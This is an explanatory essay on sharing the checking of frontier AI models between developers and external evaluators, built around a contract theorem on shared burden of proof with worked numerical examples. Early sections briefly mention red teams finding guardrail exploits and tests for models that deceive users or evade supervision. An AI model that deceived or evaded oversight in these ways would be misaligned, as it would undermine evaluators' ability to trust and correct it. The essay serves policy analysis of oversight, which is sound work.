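# Splitting verification between AI developers and external evaluators: does it reduce the effort each must spend?

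## What does it mean to share the checking of a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Its developer, the company that builds it, tests it before release to find out, among other things, whether it could help someone do serious harm. An organization outside the company, called an external evaluator, may then test the model again or review the developer's results. Some external evaluators are part of government, like the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI); others are non-profits, like METR, or commercial auditors. The two sets of tests overlap a good deal and both take up specialists' time, so the developer and evaluator might each be able to do less by splitting the work.

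Economists have studied a very similar problem. *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) considers two parties dividing a sum whose true size only one of them knows. Either can pay to prove the size, and the party writing the contract does best when both work at the proof and the split depends on who supplied it. Applying this to AI requires defining some terms and being careful about what "less" effort means.

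### What an evaluation is, and what it uses up

An evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of how a model performs or behaves. Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance, for instance whether it can plan a laboratory procedure or break into a simulated network. The most direct kind is the uplift study, in which researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, set everyone the same task, and compare the results. Behaviour tests look at what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, such as whether it deceives a user or evades supervision. In safeguard tests, testers (a "red team") play the attacker and try to get past the refusals and filters that the developer has added. Attackers often succeed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann,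 Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use.

Developers mostly want to show that a model lacks a given harmful capability. Testers can show that a model has one by catching it in use, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence, since a better prompt or another week of trying might have brought the capability out. Casper and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

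Computing is the easiest part of an evaluation to price. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 for running one AI agent through eight general benchmarks. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, ten models cost $11,737 in total, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone cost an estimated $3,003. None of these figures comes from a test for danger. Danger tests may well cost more, because they can need many more attempts and purpose-built tools. In these tests, people probably cost more than computing, since experts must write the tasks, get the model to perform at its best and read the transcripts, and uplift studies also need participants.

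An external evaluator also needs access to the model, which only the developer can give before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on new data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, which allows the most accurate tests but also risks the most damaging leaks.

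Verification also takes time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week with each, as Charnock and colleagues note. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but seldom has time to build new ones or rerun those that broke. Giving evaluators more time also burdens the developer, whose staff have to set up secure access and answer questions. A later release may also mean losing customers to a less cautious competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this pressure among the market failures in the field. Verification effort covers the staff time, computing and access that a party puts into finding proof, as well as the delay it accepts.

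### One claim, three ways to check it

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no serious help to an untrained person trying to grow a dangerous virus. The developer defines "no serious help" to mean that novices with the model get no further, working on a harmless stand-in, than novices with a search engine. This is a claim of inability, meaning that the model is safe because it lacks the knowledge, whether or not it would refuse to share it. Fewer real developers can make such a claim than once could. Several now report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, according to Casper and colleagues. Those developers have to argue that their safeguards hold. This example uses the claim of inability because it is simpler.

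One way to handle the claim is to have the developer prove it alone, usually with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Readers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. So the developer asks biologists which abilities would amount to serious help, tests for each, runs the uplift study, and explains in writing why the results support the claim. A reviewer reads the document, and a regulator or the company's board decides. The developer knows the model best and has complete access to it, so this is probably the way to run the tests with the least effort. But it leaves the choice of tests, and of what to report, with the party that wants to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points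 to the poor record of companies in other industries that assess themselves. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, unacceptable risk begins at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. No uplift study can measure a probability that small, so the conclusion depends mostly on the argument rather than the test results.

Alternatively, the developer could hand over the model and leave the proving to the evaluator. When the model declines to answer, the evaluator can't tell from outside whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing. To find out, the evaluator needs a version without the refusal training and with the filters off. It would also help to know how much virology was in the training data, which only the developer knows. The evaluator is therefore likely to need more effort than the developer would to reach the same confidence,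 and with a week of black-box access it may not reach it at all. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluators to certify that a system is safe. The evaluator also wouldn't be working entirely alone, because the developer would still have to supply the modified model, a secure connection and someone to answer questions.

In the third arrangement, both the developer and the evaluator check the model. The developer runs its uplift study and shares the transcripts. The evaluator reruns a sample, looks for abilities that the study's design would have missed, and tries to draw them out itself. Much current practice is some version of this. OpenAI groups its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says external evaluators help confirm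 that a developer's internal testing methods are effective. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave it internal documents, answered questions in writing, and let it interview key employees.

In this third arrangement, the developer and evaluator can check the model sequentially or simultaneously. Under sequential checking, the evaluator waits and tests only if the developer fails to supply proof. This saves the evaluator work but takes longer if both have to test. Under simultaneous checking, both start at once, which is faster, but some of the work turns out to be unnecessary.

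### Who produces the evidence, and who loses without it

Lawyers distinguish two meanings of "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if, at the end, the evidence is missing or inconclusive. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) gives the example of self-defence in a criminal trial. The defendant may have to produce evidence of self-defence, but the prosecution has to persuade the court that it did not happen, and loses the point if doubt remains. Hay asks in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* who should carry the burden when a court can learn the facts only if one of the parties presents them. A regulator that depends on a developer for access to an unreleased model is in a similar position.

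In the virus case, the two burdens can fall in any combination. Under a strict safety-case rule, the developer carries both. It must produce the evidence, and it can't release the model if the evidence fails to convince. A different rule could have the evaluator do all the testing and block the release until it finishes. The evaluator then produces the evidence while the developer bears the loss, so the developer has a strong reason to make the evaluator's work easy. If the model can instead be released unless someone shows it to be dangerous, the evaluator may run the same tests, but the public bears the loss and the developer has a strong reason to delay access. A developer might also have to submit test results but remain free to release the model whatever the results are. In that case, the developer produces the evidence and the public bears the loss.

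### The party that sets the terms

Economists analyse such arrangements in terms of a principal, who sets the terms, and an agent, who responds to them and knows things the principal does not. Here the agent is the company, not an AI agent. In the textbook version, as in *Decision-facilitating information in hidden-action setups* (2019), the principal cannot see how hard the agent works, so it ties the agent's pay to the result. The contract binds both sides once the agent accepts it.

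Private information is what the agent knows and the principal does not, and a frontier developer has a great deal of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training data, safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal evaluations, and notes that much of this stays undisclosed. In the virus case, the developer may have seen an early version of the model do worryingly well on a virology test, and nobody outside the company would know.

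Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to checks and rewards that it may later prefer to skip. Suppose a regulator announces that it will run its own tests on the virus claim however good the developer's evidence looks. If the evidence then looks excellent, spending a month on more tests seems wasteful, and the regulator is tempted to approve the model without them. A developer that foresees this can put its effort into making the evidence look good. The announcement changes the developer's behaviour only if the developer believes that the regulator will run the tests, so the same threat is more effective from a regulator that can bind itself, by statute for example.

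A regulator with power over release is the natural principal. An external evaluator can stand in for the regulator if the regulator has authorized it to demand access and has attached consequences to its findings. Many evaluators have neither. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers share non-public information, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

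When a developer hires its own evaluator in this way, there is no principal. The developer picks the evaluator and decides how much access to give it, and no party above them has promised to reward the developer for good evidence or threatened to punish it for bad. The same holds for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI could each decide how much access to give. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced near-employee access for METR, while NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

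### Less effort for whom, and at what standard

"Sharing the checks reduces effort" can mean that one particular party does less, that developer and evaluator together do less, or that together they do less while the result stays equally trustworthy. The virus case shows how one of these can be true without the others. The figures below are invented and count effort in person-weeks (one person working for one week).

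| Arrangement | Developer | Evaluator | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer proves alone | 20 | 2 | 22 | 10% |
| Evaluator investigates alone | 3 | 30 | 33 | 10% |
| Both check thoroughly | 11 | 14 | 25 | 10% |
| Both check briefly | 7 | 7 | 14 | 25% |

The miss rate is the probability that the checking passes a model that has the dangerous ability. In the thorough version of joint checking, each party's check misses such a model a little under a third of the time, and both checks miss it a tenth of the time. In the brief version, each check misses it half the time, and both miss it a quarter of the time.

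Whether sharing reduces effort depends on which party is counted and what arrangement sharing replaces. When an evaluator that used to investigate alone shares the work, its effort falls from 30 weeks to 14, while the developer's rises from 3 to 11. The total falls from 33 to 25, and the miss rate is unchanged. If sharing instead replaces a safety case that the developer proved alone, the developer saves 9 weeks, the evaluator spends 12 more, and the total rises by 3.

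The brief joint check takes by far the least total effort, but it provides less assurance. How much that matters depends on the level of assurance required, meaning how small the remaining chance of an undetected problem must be. If one model in five had the dangerous ability, a 10% miss rate would leave a 2% chance that a model is dangerous and passes anyway, and a 25% miss rate would leave a 5% chance. A regulator that insists on 2% cannot count the reduction from 25 weeks to 14 as a saving, because the two parties would have to add weeks until the miss rate fell back to 10%.

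Even the 10% in the table holds for the developer alone only if its tests are honest and its report is complete, and for the two together only if their misses are independent. If both rely on the same public benchmark and the same ways of prompting the model, the evaluator will tend to miss whatever the developer missed, and the true figure could be closer to a third. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether these conditions hold. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company. They place the best current practice at the first level. An auditor could rule out serious deception at the fourth, but they consider both the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

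## What does the theorem on shared burden of proof show?

Economists first studied costly proof in a setting where one party knows how much money there is and the other can find out only through an audit. Kattwinkel and Preusser extend this problem by also letting the informed party pay to prove its own case. Their theorem describes how much each party spends on proof when the uninformed party writes the contract in its own interest.

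### When only the principal can check

Many firms borrow through simple bonds, which pay a fixed amount however well the firm does. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, attributed this to the cost of checking what a firm has earned. In the model, a firm's project earns a random return that only the firm sees. An investor can learn the return through an audit, which is always accurate but uses up some of the money. Before the project starts, the firm and the investor agree which returns will lead to an audit and what the firm will pay in each case.

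The firm will later report whatever costs it least, which limits what the two can agree. All unaudited returns must carry the same payment, because otherwise the firm would always report the one with the smallest payment. When there is an audit, the payment and the cost of the audit must total less than that fixed amount, or the firm would pay the fixed amount to avoid the audit. Townsend proved that the best contract of this kind requires audits only for low returns. Debt works this way. The firm pays a fixed sum if it can, and if it can't, it declares bankruptcy, outsiders go through its books, and it pays less.

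Deterring lies does not require auditing every low report. Suppose the fixed payment is 60, and a firm that has earned 100 considers reporting 20. If it pays the 60, it keeps 40. If it reports 20, hands that over and is not audited, it keeps 80. When a firm caught lying loses everything, an audit probability of one half reduces the amount it can expect to keep by lying to 40, the same as it keeps by being honest. Townsend showed that random audits can do better than guaranteed audits, and called this a major criticism of the contract with guaranteed audits.

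*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies random audits in a model where a principal tries to extract money from an agent of unknown wealth. The working-paper version, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder*, describes the two as the American tax service and a taxpayer. In the efficient schemes, wealthier agents pay more before any audit and are less likely to be audited, and the principal gives rebates after an audit. Kattwinkel and Preusser find a similar pattern for the principal. Their result about the agent is new, because the agent in the earlier models cannot search for evidence.

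### Letting the agent prove its own case

In Kattwinkel and Preusser's model, the agent holds a surplus whose size, x, only the agent knows. The principal knows the range of possible values and how likely each one is, and has funds of its own, τ. The surplus could be a citizen's wealth, which the state wants to tax, or an entrepreneur's profit, which an investor wants a share of. It could also be money left over from a public project. In that case the state gives a monopolist enough to cover the highest possible cost, only the monopolist learns the true cost, and the state tries to get the rest back.

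The agent first makes an advance payment y. Since the agent can't hand over money it doesn't have, the payment proves at no cost that the surplus is at least y. Proving that the surplus is no larger than y is costly. (A developer that wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability faces much the same problem.) Either party can look for conclusive evidence, which reveals x exactly. A party's effort is the probability that it finds this evidence, so an effort of 0.5 means an even chance. The agent's effort e_A costs c_A(e_A), the principal's effort e_P costs c_P(e_P), and each party gets one attempt.

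The contract then runs as follows:

1. The agent advances y.
2. The principal recommends an effort e_A(y). The agent chooses its actual effort in secret and, if it finds evidence, decides whether to present it.
3. If the agent has presented evidence, the principal does not search. Otherwise the principal makes the effort e_P(y) to which it committed in advance.
4. If the evidence shows that the agent held something back, the principal seizes the whole surplus. If not, the principal keeps y and pays a refund, which is r_A(y) if the agent supplied the evidence, r_P(y) if the principal did, and r_0(y) if nobody did.

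Each refund must be between 0 and y + τ, which is everything the principal then has. Both parties care only about the money they end up with, minus the cost of their own effort. Because risk doesn't matter to either of them, the contract only settles who gets the money and who does the checking, whereas the parties in Townsend's model signed a contract to share risk.

Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that the principal loses nothing by using contracts in which an honest agent hands over the whole surplus and may get some of it back. The refunds are large enough to make full payment the agent's best choice. The proof also shows why the agent moves first. Once the agent has proved the size of the surplus, the principal can base the division on the truth, and searching would only add effort. So the principal waits, and searches only if the agent hands over nothing.

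The contract gives every agent a reason to be honest, so the principal's searches never catch anyone and can only confirm what the agent has already paid over. The principal will be tempted to skip them, so the contract works only if the principal can commit to its effort. The agent makes no such commitment, and because the principal can't see the agent's effort, it has to pay for results instead.

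### What it costs to make the agent search

Take an agent that has honestly advanced its full surplus. If it finds no evidence, it can still expect something back. With probability e_P the principal finds evidence and refunds r_P, and otherwise the refund is r_0. Call the average of the two R:

R = e_P × r_P + (1 − e_P) × r_0

Presenting evidence brings r_A instead. The agent's gain from success is r_A − R, which works as a bonus for proof. An agent that makes effort e collects the bonus with probability e and pays c_A(e) for the attempt, so it chooses e to make

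e × (r_A − R) − c_A(e)

as large as possible. It keeps raising its effort until the cost of a little more equals the bonus. Writing c_A' for that marginal cost (the slope of the cost curve), the agent makes the effort e_A when

r_A − R = c_A'(e_A).

Putting this bonus back into the agent's gain gives the evidence rent, which is what the agent earns from searching after paying for the search:

u_A(e_A) = e_A × c_A'(e_A) − c_A(e_A)

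The rent is positive because the marginal cost of effort rises. The bonus has to cover the marginal cost of the last unit of effort, but the agent earns it at the same rate on all the earlier units, whose marginal cost is lower. In their paper's figures, Kattwinkel and Preusser use the cost function c_A(e) = e⁴, whose slope is 4e³. To get an effort of 0.5, the principal must offer a bonus of 0.5. The agent collects it half the time, for an expected 0.25, and the search effort costs 0.0625, which leaves a rent of 0.1875. With this cost function, the rent is always three times the agent's cost of effort.

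The principal can't recover the rent by charging the agent a fee for the chance to earn the bonus, as an employer might with workers, because the agent has already handed over all it has. The principal can only accept the rent or reduce it by asking for less effort, since more effort always means a larger rent.

### The two jobs of the agent's effort

When the agent finds evidence, the principal doesn't have to search. This saving is the more obvious reason to have the agent look. For a given effort by the principal, the two parties' expected costs together are

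c_A(e_A) + (1 − e_A) × c_P(e_P)

and Kattwinkel and Preusser call the agent effort that minimizes this sum efficient. At the efficient level, c_A'(e_A) = c_P(e_P), so one more bit of effort costs the agent exactly what it saves the principal.

If the agent's only use were to save the principal searches, the principal would want less than the efficient level of effort. The bonus equals the agent's marginal cost, which at the efficient level equals the full cost of the principal's own search. The principal would therefore pay the same amount whether the agent found the evidence or the principal had to search, and the agent would keep the whole saving. To keep some of the saving, the principal has to offer a smaller bonus and accept less effort from the agent.

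The agent's effort also rewards honesty. Consider an agent with surplus x that advances only y. It won't look for evidence, because all it could prove is its own lie. If the principal finds evidence, the agent loses everything. Otherwise it keeps what it hid, plus any refund for cases where nobody has proof. Its expected payoff is

(1 − e_P(y)) × (x − y + r_0(y)).

If the same agent is honest, it gets R(x) + u_A(e_A(x)), and the contract works only if this is at least as much as the agent could get from its best lie. The evidence rent appears only in the honest agent's payoff, so the principal's payment for proof gives agents a reason both to search and to tell the truth.

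Only an agent whose surplus is x can prove that it is x, so a larger reward r_A(x) doesn't tempt other agents to claim x. A larger refund r_P(x) doesn't either, because a liar who is found out gets no refund. But a liar who escapes detection does collect the no-proof refund r_0(x), so the larger it is, the harder the principal has to search to keep other agents from claiming x.

The principal is maximizing its own profit throughout, and the total cost of checking is only one part of that. From an honest agent with surplus x it expects

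x − R − u_A(e_A) − c_A(e_A) − (1 − e_A) × c_P(e_P).

The last two terms are the costs of searching, and R and u_A are money that the agent keeps. A principal will accept a higher total cost if it keeps more of the surplus as a result, and this happens with agents that have a large surplus. So the theorem does not establish that sharing the burden of proof minimizes effort. Kattwinkel and Preusser suggest only that evidence from the agent may lower the total cost at some levels of surplus. The agent certainly does more than in the one-sided models, where it does no searching.

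### Why the principal checks large payments less

The principal searches hardest after small advance payments, because these leave a firm more to gain from lying. For the firm with 100, suppose again that honesty costs 60, and that a liar loses all 100 if caught and only its advance if not. If the firm advances 20, the principal needs an effort of 1/2 to make lying cost as much as honesty on average, since half of 100 plus half of 20 is 60. If it advances 40, an effort of 1/3 is enough, and if it advances 50, an effort of 1/5 is enough.

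In general, let λ(z) be the smallest loss that an agent with surplus z could expect from lying. An honest agent must not lose more than this. To keep an agent with surplus z from claiming y, the principal's effort has to be at least

(λ(z) − y) / (z − y)

and the principal chooses the lowest effort that deters every agent with more than y. Since λ(z) is never more than z, the fraction falls as y rises. The formula holds wherever the no-proof refund is zero. At the highest levels of surplus that refund is positive and the calculation changes, but Kattwinkel and Preusser show that the principal's effort still never rises with the payment, though it can stay flat for a stretch.

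The agents most tempted to claim y have well over y, because an agent that is caught loses everything and hiding a small amount isn't worth that risk. For example, a firm with 100 would gain 80 by claiming 20 and getting away with it. If the principal gives this firm one more unit for being honest, it can lower its effort after payments of 20 by 1/80 and the firm will still not lie. The principal's best choice is the level of effort at which the cost of that extra unit equals the saving on searches at 20, with each weighted by how common such agents are. If there are many firms with 20 for each one with 100, the principal will tend to leave the richer firm more money, because lowering its effort at 20 saves many searches.

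Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that the principal never puts in enough effort to be certain of finding evidence. Suppose an honest agent with the highest possible surplus lost everything. It would then have nothing to lose by lying, and to stop it from claiming slightly less, the principal would have to be certain of finding evidence after every payment just below the top. That would take more effort than it is worth, so the principal leaves the top agent something. Every other honest agent also keeps something. Because a liar would give up this sure gain, the principal can deter everyone with slightly less effort than it would need to find every lie and take everything.

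The principal's effort is also above zero at every wealth level except the highest. The first bit of effort is almost no burden, and it lets the principal take more from richer agents who would otherwise be tempted to claim that level of wealth. No agent is richer than the one at the top, so a search there would deter no one. The agent also searches at every level except the highest, because its first bit of effort is almost no burden either and sometimes saves the principal a search.

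These results depend on the mild condition that some agents have a surplus just below the maximum and no positive fraction of agents has exactly the maximum. If only two sizes of surplus are possible, and the large one is much larger and much more likely than the small one, the principal may do best to take everything from the rich agent, even though it must then check every claim to be poor.

### The five intervals

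The agent's effort changes in a more complicated way. As the surplus increases, this effort falls, rises, falls, rises and falls again, so Kattwinkel and Preusser divide the range of surpluses into five intervals.

| Surplus | Agent's effort | Compared with the efficient level | Refunds in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-low | Falls | Below | Only for the agent's proof |
| Low | Rises | Below, reaching it at the upper end | Only for the agent's proof, and growing |
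| Middle | Falls | Equal | Also for the principal's proof, growing to its maximum |
| High | Rises | Above | The same two, with the principal's-proof refund at its maximum |
| Super-high | Falls to zero at the top | Above | Also when nobody has proof |

The pattern depends on how much surplus the principal must leave with honest agents and the most efficient way to do so. An agent with surplus x will lie unless it keeps at least x − λ(x), its information rent. An agent with more surplus has more to lose from lying, so λ(x) rises with x, but it rises more slowly than x because the principal can never seize more than the whole surplus. The information rent therefore grows with x.

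The principal can pay it in three ways. The first is a bonus for the agent's own proof. While the agent's effort is below the efficient level, each unit the agent gains costs the principal less than one unit, because the extra effort also saves on searches. Above that level it costs more than one unit, because part of the effort is wasted. The second is a refund after the principal's own search has confirmed the payment. This costs exactly one unit for each unit the agent gains, but it cannot exceed y + τ. The third is a refund when nobody has proof. This is the most awkward method, because undetected liars also collect the refund and the principal must search harder to deter them.

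In the super-low interval, the principal doesn't need to pay for honesty. An agent with the lowest possible surplus has nothing smaller to claim, and those just above it also strictly prefer to tell the truth. The bonus is there only to save on searches. The principal raises it until the last unit just pays for itself, which happens when the agent's effort minimizes

c_A(e_A) + (1 − e_A) × c_P(e_P) + u_A(e_A).

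These are the total costs of searching plus the agent's rent, which keeps effort below the efficient level. With the cost function e⁴, the agent's effort is about 63% of the efficient level. As the surplus rises, the principal searches less and the agent has less to save, so the agent's effort falls too. The rent falls with that effort, so within this interval an agent with a slightly larger surplus receives slightly less rent.

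At the start of the low interval, lying becomes as attractive as honesty, and from there the principal must pay the information rent. It pays through a larger bonus, which is still the cheapest way. In this interval the evidence rent equals the information rent, u_A(e_A(x)) = x − λ(x). As the information rent grows, the evidence rent must grow too, which requires increasing effort from the agent until that effort reaches the efficient level.

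Beyond that point, a larger bonus would induce wasteful effort. In the middle interval, the principal therefore keeps the agent's effort efficient and pays the rest of the information rent through the refund after its own search. Because the principal exerts less effort, the agent's efficient effort is also lower, so the agent's effort falls again. The refund grows until, at the upper end of the interval, an honest agent confirmed by the principal's search gets back its entire advance payment and also receives all of the principal's private funds.

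That refund is already at its maximum, so in the high interval the principal again uses the bonus for the agent's own proof, even though each unit the agent gains now costs the principal more than one unit. The agent searches harder than is needed to keep the total cost down, but the principal accepts this because the extra rent keeps rich agents honest.

Eventually the wasted effort is as large a loss as the extra searches that a no-proof refund would require. The super-high interval starts at this point, and the principal begins to refund something even when nobody has found evidence. The agent's effort then falls along with the principal's. At the very top of the interval, neither searches, and the agent receives its refund without proof.

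Under the terms for the first four intervals, an honest agent gets nothing back if neither party finds evidence. In the super-low and low intervals, it gets nothing back even if the principal's search confirms that it told the truth. In the previous section's legal terms, the two parties share the burden of production, but the agent bears the burden of persuasion for all but the largest surpluses. The agent therefore has much to gain from finding the proof itself, which makes its bonus effective.

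Kattwinkel and Preusser rewrote their abstract in October 2025 to emphasize that the principal uses up its means of payment in a particular order. The rewritten abstract still includes the five intervals and the principal's falling effort. The abstract Preusser posted for the 2026/27 academic job market omits the five intervals and gives more space to a new solution method, which starts from an existing contract and improves it locally. Neither abstract contradicts the results of the March 2025 version, which works out the intervals in full, but abstracts are too short to show whether the assumptions behind the results have changed.

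### What the proof assumes about costs and funds

Each party's cost of effort starts at zero and rises at an increasing rate, and the first bit of effort adds almost nothing to it. If even a brief search had a substantial fixed cost, the argument that both parties should always do at least a little searching would fail.

The principal's funds must satisfy

τ ≥ c_A'(1) > c_P(1).

Here c_A'(1) is the bonus that would make the agent find evidence with certainty. The principal can afford this bonus, but it is more than the principal would spend to find the evidence with certainty on its own. So the principal always has enough money to motivate the agent and never wants to push the agent's effort to 1. If the principal's funds are too small, they can cap the agent's effort at some levels of surplus. If the second inequality fails, the agent may prove its case every time over some ranges of surplus.

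Two further conditions are more technical. The first requires the lowest surplus and the principal's funds together to be large enough relative to how steeply costs rise. Kattwinkel and Preusser use this condition to show that the principal's effort keeps falling in the super-high interval. Without it, the efforts could jump at some points, but there would still be exactly five intervals. The second requires the expected bonus, e × c_A'(e), to grow at an increasing rate as the principal asks for more effort. Many ordinary cost functions, including e⁴, satisfy this.

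The condition on funds is hard to meet. With the cost functions in the paper's figures, e⁴ for the agent and 2e² for the principal, τ would have to be at least 4, which is four times the largest possible surplus. The figures use a τ of 0.2 or less, so they show the shape of the solution but fall outside the case that the theorem formally covers.

A principal with very large funds can offer a huge refund for the rare case in which its own search confirms an honest payment. This keeps rich agents honest with very little searching. The high interval shrinks away because the principal no longer needs to pay for wasteful effort by the agent. With unlimited funds there is no best contract, because the principal could always do better by offering a larger prize with a smaller probability.

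### Improving a contract that already exists

The five intervals and their order do not depend on how many agents there are at each level of surplus, though where the intervals begin and end does. To show this, Kattwinkel and Preusser call a contract tight if there is no way to raise the principal's profit from some agents, or the loss that some agents would face from lying, without lowering one or the other for somebody. Every tight contract in which the principal's effort is ever strictly between 0 and 1 has the five intervals, and at least one optimal contract is always tight.

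The paper also gives a procedure for tightening any contract:

1. Work out what agents at each level of surplus would lose from their best lie. Where a richer agent would lose less than a poorer one, raise the richer agent's figure to match.
2. Cut the refunds at each level to the minimum that keeps agents honest and their effort unchanged.
3. Recalculate the losses from lying under the new refunds.
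4. Choose the most profitable efforts and refunds at each level separately, making sure that those losses don't shrink.

The resulting contract is at least as profitable as the original at every level of surplus, and the principal doesn't need to know how common each level is. A tax authority that already audits people who declare moderate wealth could use this result to check whether paying them for their own evidence would cut its audit costs.

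Kattwinkel and Preusser apply the procedure to a poorly designed debt contract, in which the lender checks every borrower who pays less than a fixed amount and pays an unnecessary premium to everyone who pays in full. The procedure removes the premium, then adds a payment for defaulting borrowers who can prove that they have nothing more to give. The result is Townsend's debt contract with a relief clause, in which the lender checks only if the borrower has not supplied the proof. With the cost functions from the figures, the borrower supplies it half the time.

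This contract is tight, but under the condition on the top of the range it is never optimal. The lender always finds evidence when a defaulting borrower has no proof, which is more than deterrence requires, as in Townsend's original contract. To do better, the lender would have to search with less than certainty and let some of the richer borrowers keep a little more. The tightening procedure rules out this change because it allows no loss of profit at any level. Whether the change is profitable overall, and how far to take it, depends on how many rich and poor borrowers there are.

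## How much does each party save in the theorem?

The savings depend on each party's cost of finding proof. In Kattwinkel and Preusser's figures, effort e costs the agent e⁴ and the principal 2e², so finding proof with certainty (e = 1) costs the agent 1 and the principal 2. The example below keeps these cost functions but gives the principal funds of 10, enough to meet the theorem's conditions. Surpluses range from 1 to 20, so that most exceed the cost of an audit.

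### Debt with a relief clause

The debt contract with a relief clause is the easiest contract to calculate with. The principal is a lender and the agent is a borrower who owes 8. If the borrower pays the 8, nobody checks anything. If it can't, it hands over all it has and may look for proof that it has no more. If it presents the proof, the lender pays it an amount called the relief. If it presents nothing, the lender always audits and gives nothing back. A borrower with 20 has no reason to claim it can't pay, since the audit would cost it all 20 and paying the debt costs only 8.

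Auditing every default makes this contract less than optimal for the lender, but it simplifies the arithmetic. It also holds the level of assurance fixed, because someone always proves how much a defaulting borrower has, however the two parties divide the work.

Take a borrower with 5. Under a plain debt contract the lender spends 2 on the audit and is left with 3. Under the relief clause, the lender can get the borrower to make an effort e by offering a relief equal to the borrower's marginal cost, 4e³. It pays this with probability e and audits with probability 1 − e, so it expects to spend

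4e⁴ + 2(1 − e).

The slope of this expression is 16e³ − 2, which is zero at e = 0.5. The relief is then 0.5. The lender pays it half the time, at an expected cost of 0.25, and audits the other half, at an expected cost of 1. Its total expected cost is 1.25, which leaves the lender with 3.75 of the borrower's 5.

The lender could also make the borrower prove its case every time. This requires relief of 4, which equals the borrower's marginal cost at an effort of 1, and the lender has to pay it to every defaulting borrower. The table compares these arrangements with the efficient one, which has the lowest total cost of checking.

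| Who finds the proof | Borrower's effort | Borrower's cost | Audit cost | Total cost | Borrower's net gain | Lender's outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both, on the lender's best terms | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1.0625 | 0.1875 | 1.25 |
| Both, at the efficient effort | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 2 |
| Borrower only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The lender's outlay is its audit cost plus the relief it expects to pay. The borrower's net gain is its evidence rent.

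Compared with a lender that does all the checking, the split halves the audit cost and cuts the total cost by 47%. The borrower does more work, but its added cost is smaller than the saving on audits. Compared with a borrower that always proves its case, the split cuts the borrower's cost by 94% and the lender's outlay by more than two thirds, but raises the total cost from 1 to 1.0625. The split is still the lender's preferred division of the work, because a borrower that always searches is so expensive to reward.

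The efficient effort solves 4e³ = 2, which gives about 0.79, but the lender stops at 0.5. If it raised the borrower's effort to 0.6, its expected audit cost would fall by 0.20 and the borrower's search cost would rise by 0.07, so the total would fall by 0.13. But the lender would have to raise the relief from 0.50 to 0.86 for all of the borrower's successes, including those that the smaller relief already produced. Its expected payments would rise by 0.27, more than the 0.20 it would save on audits. At the efficient effort, the borrower would keep the whole saving of 1.19.

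All these savings come from borrowers who default. If 30 borrowers in 100 can't pay the 8, the lender spends 37.5 on average instead of 60, and it spends nothing on the other 70 under either contract.

### When the lender threatens a less thorough audit

The best contracts use less than certain audits. Suppose that after some payment an effort of 0.5 is enough to deter liars. The lender then makes a search that succeeds half the time, at a cost of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. (It could also toss a coin and do a complete audit on heads, but this would cost 1 on average.)

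If the borrower needs no extra reward for honesty, the lender chooses the borrower's effort, e, to minimize 4e⁴ + 0.5(1 − e). This gives an effort of about 0.31 and a relief of 0.125. The efficient effort is 0.5, where the borrower's marginal cost equals 0.5.

| Who looks for proof | Borrower's effort | Borrower's cost | Audit cost | Total cost | Lender's outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
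| Both, on the lender's best terms | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Both, at the efficient effort | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Borrower only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The savings are smaller than when audits are certain, both in absolute terms and as proportions. The lender's effort falls by 24% instead of 37.5%, and the total effort falls by 30% instead of 47%. Having the borrower do everything now takes twice as much effort as having the lender do everything. A principal whose own checks already take little effort has less to gain from the agent's proof.

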